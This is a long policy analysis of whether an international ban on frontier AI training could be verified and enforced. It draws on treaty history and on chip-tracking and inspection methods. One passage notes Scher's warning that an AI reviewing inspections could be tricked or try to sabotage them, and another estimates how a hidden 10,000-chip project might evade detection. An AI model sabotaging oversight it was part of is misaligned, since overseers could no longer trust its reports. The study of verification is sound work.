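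The system was only partly decentralised. The United States was never a single controller, since it could not stop the Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan or North Korea from getting the bomb. But the system was not a coalition of equals either. The United States acted much like an authority over South Korea and Taiwan, though it was only a rival to the Soviet Union. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that a coalition with a dominant member can restrain countries that depend on that member, but much weaker evidence that equals can restrain one another.

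An AI ban would need both. American control over advanced chips might hold back many smaller countries in the way Miller describes. But the countries closest to the dangerous experiments are the United States and China, and neither depends on the other as Taiwan depended on the United States. The NPT avoided a similar problem by letting the five strongest nuclear powers keep their weapons.

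## What comparisons across many treaties show

The history of a single treaty can be misleading because its outcome depends so much on the weapon, the rivals and luck, so some researchers have compared many treaties. They mostly agree that open violations are uncommon, but they disagree about whether this means that treaties restrain anyone.

### Do states keep the treaties they sign?

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states tend to keep their treaties. Governments spend years negotiating a treaty, so it tends to suit their interests. Once it is in force, officials follow it routinely, and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade the rest. The paper also argues that most breaches are not deliberate. A treaty may be ambiguous, for instance, or a poor country may lack the officials to carry it out. On this view, discussion and technical help usually do more good than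 punishment.

Chayes and Chayes say they assume a general tendency to comply because the assumption is useful, and they think nobody could verify it. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no sensible way to turn that into a compliance rate. Their article therefore does not show that compliance is high, although readers sometimes cite it that way.

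Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that violations are rare but explain it differently. They think most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. Suppose a hundred states consider a ban on some weapon. Ninety don't want the weapon, and all of them sign. Ten want it, and two of those sign and then cheat. The compliance rate is 90 out of 92, or about 98 percent, but the treaty has not changed what anyone did, which is known as the selection problem. Downs and colleagues compare judging treaties by their compliance rates to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has cut its rehearsals can still play cleanly if it switches to easier music.

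The important measure is how far a treaty makes its members depart from what they would otherwise have done, which Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. Two rounds of punishment are enough to protect a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement as the cuts deepen.

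Several treaties fit this pattern. The SALT II agreement of 1979 let the superpowers' nuclear arsenals grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly as both already planned. In trade, cooperation did become deeper, and enforcement became stricter too. A country that lost a dispute could block the ruling under the old world trade rules, but under the World Trade Organization a ruling stands unless every member votes to reject it.

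The treaties that cut American and Soviet forces around the end of the Cold War are harder to explain, because they were deep but had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much that nobody can say what it would have done without the treaties. That may be right, but it lets them discount some of the best evidence against their theory.

They suspect that the most effective enforcement is decentralised and does not need every member to take part, and they do not conclude that deep agreements need a central authority. Chayes and Chayes admit that states may refuse strict rules and settle for looser ones if they doubt that others will comply. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. An AI ban would be deep for the leading countries, so the good record of shallow treaties is weak evidence of how well such a ban would work.

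### Warships, whales and oil tankers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of the major powers' navies and of individual warships. Its terms were demanding, and several members deliberately broke them. Downs and colleagues report that a Japanese cruiser and an Italian one were each 20 percent larger than announced, and that two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over their limit. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

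Rules against oil pollution worked better after governments changed what they regulated. From 1954 they limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching, and many ships ignored the limits. In 1978 they began to require separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with oil. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has these tanks, and the port can detain a ship that lacks the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine for dumping oil. Almost all tankers complied, even though the separate tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

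The tanker rules worked without a world maritime police because each port enforced them on the ships that called there. Countries in an AI agreement could try something similar by regulating chips and data centers, which are easier to see than research. But crews have little reason to dump oily ballast water once their tanker has the right tanks, while researchers can still look for better algorithms with fewer chips.

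Even full compliance is not always enough. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. A limit on AI training runs would fail in the same way if states set it above the dangerous level, even if they obeyed it.

### Fifty-three treaties in one analysis

The largest attempt to measure what treaties achieve is a 2022 review by the legal scholar Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They used methods from medicine, where researchers pool many studies of a drug to estimate its effect. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties,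 gave enough detail to combine (Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*).

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties to gain diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them. A government could sign an AI agreement for the same reason.

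Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help. The review counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence on a violator. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also seemed to do better, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

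This is fairly weak evidence about arms bans, even though it seems to strongly support putting penalties into an AI treaty. The review covered only treaties with more than two countries, so it excluded the main American–Soviet arms agreements. "Oversight" in a human rights treaty often means a committee that reads governments' own reports, while in a nuclear treaty it can mean inspectors taking samples. "Enforcement" is also broad, since Poirier and Hoffman count expulsion from a treaty's bodies as well as financial sanctions. Syria's loss of its voting rights in the OPCW was fairly similar to such an expulsion.

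The selection problem affects these studies too, because governments choose which treaties get penalties. Enforcement will look more effective than it is if governments accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, and less effective if they add penalties where they expect the most cheating. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Researchers also cannot assign countries to treaties at random, as CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out. Still, Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both attract well-behaved states and constrain its members, so evidence that it attracts such states does not show that it has no effect. Once nearly every country has joined a treaty, as with the chemical weapons ban, too few outsiders remain for a comparison.

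An average effect across countries is also an imperfect measure of how well an AI ban would work. A treaty that changed the behaviour of two countries out of 190 might not show up in the statistics, but it could matter enormously if those two were the United States and China.

### Why stable coalitions are often small

The calculations about cartels assumed that members would carry out their threats. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asks when governments would want to. If the only way to punish a country that cheats is to abandon the agreement, the punishers suffer too, and everyone would be better off forgiving the country and starting again, which it can foresee before it cheats. The problem is worse in a large group, where one defection does little damage but the agreement's collapse hurts everybody.

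Suppose five countries can each give up 4 units of benefit to restrain themselves, and each country's restraint gives 3 units to every country, including itself. None would do it alone, because it would give up 4 to get 3. If all five do it, each gains 15 − 4 = 11. But a country that drops out still gets 12 from the other four and gives up nothing. The four are left with 8 each, so they would rather continue than all quit. Another country then has the same reason to leave, and then another, until only two remain. Those two gain 2 each. If either left, the other would stop as well and both would get nothing, so they stay. The five countries together gain 22 out of a possible 55.

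Suppose restraint costs 14 instead of 4. Each country then gains only 1 even if all five take part. If one leaves, the other four would lose 2 each by continuing, so they would stop too, and the country that left would gain nothing. All five therefore stay in.

| Cost of restraint | Each country's gain if all five take part | Countries in the stable agreement | Total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
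| 4 | 11 | 2 | 22 out of 55 |
| 14 | 1 | 5 | 5 out of 5 |

In this model, the most states cooperate when cooperation achieves the least. Barrett also works through a version in which every signatory always complies, as Chayes and Chayes might hope. The coalition is still small, because no rule of international law forces a state to sign. But if a coalition can stop its members from leaving, it can also stop them from cheating, since the most a cheat can do is behave as if it had left.

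How far this applies to AI depends on what the experiments would do. The model assumes that each extra country's restraint helps by the same amount, which is reasonable for cutting pollution but less so for an experiment that could end civilization. If four countries abstain and the fifth causes the catastrophe, the restraint of the four helps no one, including the fifth. A country that believes this can't expect to gain by free riding, so a large coalition could be easier to hold together than Barrett's example suggests. But a country that expects the experiment to succeed has a much stronger reason to leave than a polluter does.

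### What trade restrictions changed in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and foam. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, partly because its members restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stay outside. In the five-country example, when restraint costs 4, a country gains only 1 by leaving the full coalition, so a trade loss of 2 would be enough to keep it in.

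Such restrictions also become more powerful as the coalition grows, because a country that stays out loses trade with more countries. Once enough countries had joined the protocol, the rest had a good reason to follow. Richer members paid poorer ones to give up the chemicals, which made it fairer to threaten those that refused. When Russia seemed likely to miss its obligations in the 1990s, the other members threatened to restrict its trade, and Barrett reports in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the threat worked.

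The Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was believable because members had their own reasons to carry it out. Without the restrictions, CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the protocol and sold their products back to members. Members of an AI ban would also have their own reason to withhold chips from countries that refuse to join, since the chips would help those countries run the forbidden experiments. But chipmakers would lose sales and would probably press their governments for exceptions.

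The protocol was also an unusually easy case. Barrett notes that industrial countries had so much to gain from a ban that they would have wanted one even if no other country joined. The hard part was bringing in poorer countries and keeping production from moving there. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that scientists strongly agreed about the danger and that reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available. Advocates of an AI ban have neither advantage at present. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy. Restrictions used to enforce an AI ban could have the same problem.

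### The return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol had one serious violation after the 2010 deadline for all countries to stop making CFC-11, a gas used mainly to produce insulating foam. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

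Montzka's team were not treaty inspectors. The protocol relies on governments to report their own production, and no government had reported production that could explain the increase. Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published interviews in which Chinese foam makers admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. In 2019, a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used measurements from one South Korean island and one Japanese island to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Other regions had too few stations to locate the rest.

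China inspected foam factories and closed illegal plants. By 2019, both eastern Chinese and global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase. The other members pressured China but did not impose sanctions.

This was a success for a coalition without a single controller, since nobody could compel China to act, but the circumstances were favourable. The cheats appear to have been private companies saving money, and the Chinese government had little reason to protect them. CFC-11 also stays in the air for decades and spreads around the world, so scientists could detect it without entering China. A secret AI experiment would release no such gas. Even with these advantages, scientists took about five years to notice the violation. A few years of extra emissions delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, but detection that slow would come far too late for an AI experiment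 that takes a few months.

### Enough inspection, but not too much

Inspections thorough enough to reassure one side of an arms treaty may also help it attack the other. The Baruch Plan ran into this problem, while the Montreal Protocol largely avoids it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the problem is general. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, there is no deal, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

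Coe and Vaynman test this on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these three arms races account for almost 40 percent of all arming worldwide over the past two centuries. Iraq shows that the fear can be justified. Press reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998, the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq, including sites belonging to those services.

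The trade-off between verification and secrecy is easier to manage when a country can show that it is complying without revealing much else. Satellites let the superpowers count each other's missile silos without learning how accurate the missiles were, which helps explain why their first limits applied to launchers. An AI data center may be harder to inspect safely, because inspectors who could tell exactly what its computers were doing might also learn a company's methods or see military work.

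A single controller could remove part of this problem, but only after it had taken charge of every country's security. If countries had no forces of their own, it would matter less who knew their secrets. Until then, governments would have the same reason to refuse inspection as the Soviet Union had in 1946, and they would also have to trust that the controller's inspectors did not work for a rival.

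### Why firm enforcement can delay an agreement

Better enforcement can also make an agreement harder to reach, as the political scientist James Fearon pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). If both sides expect a deal to last, its exact terms matter more, and each has a reason to hold out for better ones.

Suppose two countries can gain 10 a year between them from an agreement. One of them could accept 4 a year now, or hold out for a year, gain nothing, and then get 6 a year. If the agreement will collapse two years from now, accepting brings a total of 8 and holding out brings 6. If it will last twenty years, accepting brings 80 and holding out brings 114. The other country can make the same calculation, so both may hold out for a long time.

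By this reasoning, a weak AI pledge should be easier to agree on than a binding ban. A permanent world authority should be the hardest of all, because whoever loses the argument about its design might never get another chance to change it. Members could lower the stakes by reviewing the terms every few years, but each review would give them another chance to disagree.

### The cases side by side

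The table compares the treaties and the cartels using the same criteria. The sample is small and uneven, and it leaves out bans that governments never attempted because they expected them to fail. Some entries for the benefit of cheating are rough judgments, since nobody knows exactly what a government hoped to gain.

| Case | Visible to outsiders? | Detection lag | Payoff to cheating | Punisher | Outcome |
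|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-fixing cartels | Partly, through sales and prices | Often weeks to a year | Extra sales | Other members | Many lasted for years despite some cheating |
| Warship limits, 1922 | Ships yes, exact weight no | United States missed most Japanese violations | Moderate military advantage | Nobody | Several members cheated |
| Open-air nuclear tests, 1963 | Yes, through fallout | Days | Low, as underground tests stayed legal | Nobody named | The three original parties complied |
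| Equipment on oil tankers, 1978 | Yes, in port | Until the next port inspection | Cost of the tanks | Individual ports | Almost perfect compliance |
| CFC-11 | Yes, through air samples | About 5 years | Cheaper foam | China, under outside pressure | Emissions fell back |
| Soviet biological weapons | Hardly | About 15 years | Potentially large | Nobody | Russia admitted the programme, but never opened its military laboratories |
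| Syrian chemical weapons | Declared sites only | Gaps noticed from 2014, weapons found after 2024 | A weapon in a war for survival | OPCW members; United States and allies | Partial disarmament, then further attacks |
| North Korean nuclear weapons | Partly | About 3 years | Very large | Security Council, after the first test | North Korea kept its bombs |
| Libyan nuclear programme | Hardly | About 20 years for the earliest work | Potentially large | Mainly the United States | Libya gave it up |

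The size of the payoff from cheating seems to matter more than the speed of detection. Other countries caught North Korea much sooner than Libya, but North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to accept isolation, while Libya wanted an end to sanctions. When cheating brought only modest savings or extra sales, rivals or individual ports could often keep it within tolerable limits. None of these cases shows equals stopping one another from gaining an advantage that each thought would be decisive.

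## Whether forbidden AI experiments can be detected

A ban on very large training runs is much easier to check than a ban on research. A large run needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them and a steady supply of electricity, so inspectors have physical objects to look for. Research may involve only a few people, or a few AI models, trying out an idea on a single server.

### Finding the chips

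Chips are easier to track than the buildings that house them because few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on just three makers of the fast memory that advanced AI chips use. A register could list every new chip as it leaves the factory and record each later sale and move. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying mainly on tracking chips, since secret data centers may be hard to find and several small ones can increasingly work together as one.

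Owners would declare their existing chips for the register, and inspectors would compare these declarations with sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate how much such records would reveal. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Ownership data doesn't show where the chips are, though, and Epoch's public catalogue of large data centers covers only about 15 percent of the chips.

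Current export controls are looser than a treaty would need. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, US guidance lets companies that bought controlled computing equipment without a licence keep using it until further notice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests treating export controls as a trial run for an international agreement, which would need many of the same checks.

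The biggest data centers are easy to spot. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio draws about 691 megawatts, according to an Epoch estimate reported by TechSpot. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch's researchers find such sites using land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and overhead images of cooling equipment. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one independent check among several. But Meta was not trying to hide Prometheus, so finding it is weak evidence of how well the same methods would work against a secret site.

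Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100 chips need. A site that size usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which look odd on a fairly small building. In one test, software that sorted satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than outside researchers. But the test did not include sites that anyone had tried to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could fully rule out even a hidden site with 100,000 chips.

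The table shows roughly how visible sites of different sizes are and how long each would take to complete a training run, assuming its H100s run at half their top speed.

| Chips | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 kilowatts | Nothing unusual | 8 years | 800 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 63 years |
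| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling like a hospital's | 3 weeks | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 2 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A large industrial site | 6 hours | 3 weeks |

Small sites are hard to detect, but they are slow to run large experiments. A hundred chips could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty within a year, but would need decades to reach 10^26 FLOP. People who propose such limits disagree about how large an experiment must be to be dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would prohibit runs above a fixed limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

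### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to tell a permitted chatbot from a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

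The technical layers would work a bit like a financial audit. The owner of a data center keeps a log of everything its chips do. A device on the network cables stores a short mathematical fingerprint of the data that passes through. Inspectors pick log entries at random, rerun the work in a small data center that both sides trust, and check that the fingerprints match. If 1 percent of the entries are false and a rerun always exposes a false one, 300 random reruns have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

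Inspectors also need to know that the log is complete, so they use power readings to estimate the site's total computing. If the logged runs account for nearly all of it, too little is left over for a forbidden run. This takes considerable precision. Ten thousand H100s at half speed perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take up less than 8 percent of the total. If the owner spread the run over a year, it would take up only about 0.6 percent. A higher legal limit would make the accounting much easier but leave a smaller safety margin.

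Two other methods reveal less about the owner's business. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but could not efficiently join with other groups to train a large model. A chip can also prove roughly where it is by replying to a message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. This location check works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip.

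Governments could use some of these methods tomorrow, but most need further development.

| Method | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections and cameras | Ready | Needs many inspectors and the host's consent |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Ready | Nobody can predict how much they will reveal |
| Satellite images and sales records | In use | Miss small sites and some older chips |
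| Location checks by response time | New | Depends on the security of the chip |
| Network recorders and power sensors | Early pilots | Not yet proven against a determined state |
| Rerunning work in a shared data center | Early pilots | Rivals have no data center that both trust |
| Security features inside chips | Partly available | A state may tamper with them, and older chips may need replacing |

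Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed would need years of research. Work has since begun on several of them. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot system for rerunning work on a rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification devices and publishes the results, including the failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a network recorder that works without a processor both sides have to trust, and estimates that a few engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

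A demonstration is still a long way from a device that a government would rely on for its security. IFP, another Washington think tank, wrote in August 2026 that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world were working on technical AI verification. IFP thinks a reliable international agreement made today would need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centers, with intelligence agencies doing much of the work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) still called for more research and testing to find arrangements that both countries could accept.

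An early agreement could work without mature technology, but it would be more intrusive. Inspectors with full access to a building can do by hand much of what the devices would do automatically, but fuller access puts more of the host's secrets at risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspection usable now, but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. As a last resort, inspectors can confirm that the chips are switched off.

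### Ideas that need only a few chips

Restrictions on research are harder to check because many past discoveries took very little hardware. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements in training methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Barnett then used the original paper on each improvement to estimate how much computing its experiments had taken.

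About half of the improvements needed no more hardware than the equivalent of eight H100s. About half would also have been possible under a total computing cap of around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s can reach in about three days. The original transformer experiments used one machine with eight much older and slower chips. At 2025 prices, eight H100s cost roughly $250,000, and they draw about as much power as three or four electric kettles. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

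Even so, eight chips may not be enough to make the next big discovery. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, not the failed attempts or the earlier research that each success built on. Many ideas that look good in small experiments also stop helping in larger models. Scher cites industry engineers who say this, along with research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important improvements depended on the size of the training run. A secret group could develop an idea on a small cluster, but it would have to test the idea on a bigger one to learn whether it worked, and inspectors would be more likely to notice that test.

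The experiments are also growing. In Barnett's data, excluding improvements that needed almost no computing, the amount used to develop each new improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continued until 2028, the typical improvement would take 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. But the trend comes from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of chips. Under a ban, researchers would have good reason to run smaller experiments and look for ideas that need less computing, so the trend is probably a poor guide to what a secret group would need.

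### Watching researchers as well as machines

Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways, in four groups, to check whether anyone is doing forbidden research. It does not try to settle which research an agreement should forbid.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
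| Organisations known to be high-risk | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Chips that inspectors already monitor | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, screening requests to AI models |
| Dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Stopping the spread of algorithms, data and AI models that can do research |

The methods do not work equally well against the three kinds of violator Scher considers. At established companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, software could read all the code and report only whether it breaks the rules, and auditors could work in the offices full-time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. None of this would reveal a state project that inspectors don't know exists, so Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find one. Some rogue academics and other small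 groups might give themselves away by publishing their results.

Some of the checks could catch a secret project when it tries to use what it has found. If inspectors review the code for every training run on the large clusters they monitor, they can spot a method that nobody has published. Tests of finished models might show a jump in ability that known methods and computing power can't explain, much as air samples showed that somebody was making CFC-11. Neither check would help if the project did everything on its own hidden chips and never released a model.

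Inspectors would have an easier job because few people can do this work. Scher guesses that tens of thousands are relevant to frontier AI development, which is few enough for governments to know who most of them are. Many would presumably stop if their work became a crime, so Scher speculatively estimates that a ban would cut total effort by at least 90 percent.

Even if Scher is right that research effort would fall by 90 percent, progress might slow by much less, because researchers often duplicate one another's work and the most determined ones would be the least likely to quit. At the pace of recent years, the computing needed for a given ability falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. With 90 percent less effort, the same fall would take about 42 years if progress slowed in proportion to effort, or about 13 years if it slowed only with the square root of effort. Either would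 give a coalition much more time before dangerous experiments became too small to find. However, Scher's estimate is of little use for predicting what would happen in a world where AI does most of the research.

### When AI does the research

AI may soon do most AI research itself. IFP cites evidence that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. On an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses and improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar amount of time. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

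Automation removes potential witnesses. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it in any given year. With 200 people, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 18 percent. If AI lets 20 people do the same work, the chance drops to about 2 percent.

Even 1 in 1,000 may be too hopeful for a closed society. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about 15 years before a defector exposed it. If it employed 10,000 people on average, which is probably too low, that is one decisive defector per 150,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 200 people would have less than a 1 in 700 chance of exposure each year. The rate may be unusually low, because Soviet scientists could seldom travel and many of the employees knew little about the programme as a whole. Scher would try to raise the odds by offering whistleblowers rewards, and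 asylum for them and their families. The model for the rewards is an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. It has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

A project that replaces human researchers with AI leaves fewer witnesses, but it may need more chips to run the AI. The extra chips might not help inspectors much, because running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one. The project would also need a copy of a capable model, and Scher doubts that companies' security would stop a well-equipped state from stealing one. According to IFP, Chinese models and models that anyone can download have trailed the best ones by around eight months, so keeping the best models secret might not by itself delay the project for long.

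Automation would also help inspectors. Reading every message that human scientists write would seriously invade their privacy, but fewer people object to reading everything an AI model writes. If the model runs on monitored chips, software could screen all its work for forbidden research. AI could also do some of the inspecting. IFP describes an AI inspector that would examine a rival's secret files, report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, and then erase its own memory. This might ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy, but both governments would have to trust the inspector. Scher warns that a reviewing AI could be tricked, or could even try to sabotage the inspection.

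Automation probably makes declared laboratories easier to monitor and secret ones harder to find, so it becomes more important to find the chips before an agreement starts. Scher regards secret data centers as the hardest part of the problem.

### A hidden project with 10,000 chips

Suppose a member of the coalition keeps back 10,000 H100s that it bought before the agreement. It spends a year building a secret site for them and employs 200 people there. It then starts a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The run takes about eight months and passes the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP on the third day.

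The chip register probably would not reveal the project. If roughly a million older chips are unaccounted for, another 10,000 would barely change the total. But inspectors would notice a missing shipment of new chips at the next stocktake, perhaps within weeks.

Satellites offer the best chance of early detection, since cooling equipment starts to stand out at data centers of about 10 megawatts. Analysts might spot the equipment during construction, months before the run begins. They would have to distinguish the data center from other industrial sites, but the number of data centers that large is manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide as of 2023, which was probably too low even then. Electricity records could help confirm a suspicion, but the government hiding the project might also control the records.

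At the rates used above, the chance that staff would expose the project during the 20 months of building and training is between about 0.2 and 28 percent, so the coalition could not rely on them to do so.

Nobody has measured how well these layers would work together. If they had a 10 percent chance of exposing the project each month, the eight-month run would have about a 43 percent chance of going unnoticed. If they worked equally well during the year of construction, the project would have only about a 12 percent chance of staying hidden through both construction and the run. Early detection also matters because a suspect could use the draft treaty's deadlines to delay an inspection for about six days. Inspectors who first learned of the run on the day it started would arrive after it had passed the legal limit, though they would still have months to stop it before it reached 10^26.

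Some forecasters think much larger projects could stay hidden. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips. The group estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*. Of today's 20.2 million chips, that would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000. The group stresses that it is very uncertain about this estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks a project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends heavily on how quickly the hidden project could improve its algorithms, which inspectors would find hardest to observe.

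A single controller would have about the same satellites and sales records as a coalition, but it could investigate a suspicion without waiting for a vote. To find a group with only eight chips, it would have to search homes and offices on an enormous scale or watch everyone who knows how to do the research.

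## Draft agreements for an AI ban and how they would punish defectors

Researchers have been drafting treaties to halt AI development since at least 2023. That year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The main current designs differ most in who decides that a country has cheated and who acts against it.

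| Design | Who judges | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty run by the United States and China | The two together, or each alone if they disagree | Members, alone or together |
| Trade coalition of middle powers | The coalition, by limits fixed in advance | All members at once, mainly through trade |
| Threatened sabotage | Each great power, for itself | The same power, by sabotage |
| Chips that report their use | Each government, from the chips' reports | Governments |
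| Chips that enforce limits | Several governments, when they write the rules | The chips refuse to run; governments deal with tampering |

### A treaty run by two countries

The most detailed design is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Its limits on training depend on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, every member would have to move each group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. In a new summary of the draft published in May 2026, MIRI compares 16 H100s to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Companies could keep using their existing models but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train any of them further.

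A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training code and keep a list of permitted methods. A training run between the two limits would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. If someone discovered a much more efficient training method, the head of the body could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China, the first members of that council, could each veto anything the body decided. The body would also have to share everything it learned with both countries, because Scher and colleagues expect each to insist on checking the other for itself.

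Other members would have few rights. They could suggest amendments, but the council would decide whether to adopt them, and an adopted amendment would bind everyone. A country that objected could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking machines.

The draft authorises "Protective Actions" if sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans fail. These include hacking, seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing a data center. The attacker must announce what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. Nobody has to prove what the suspect intended, because the draft treats any unauthorised work above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. These rules apply equally to countries that never signed.

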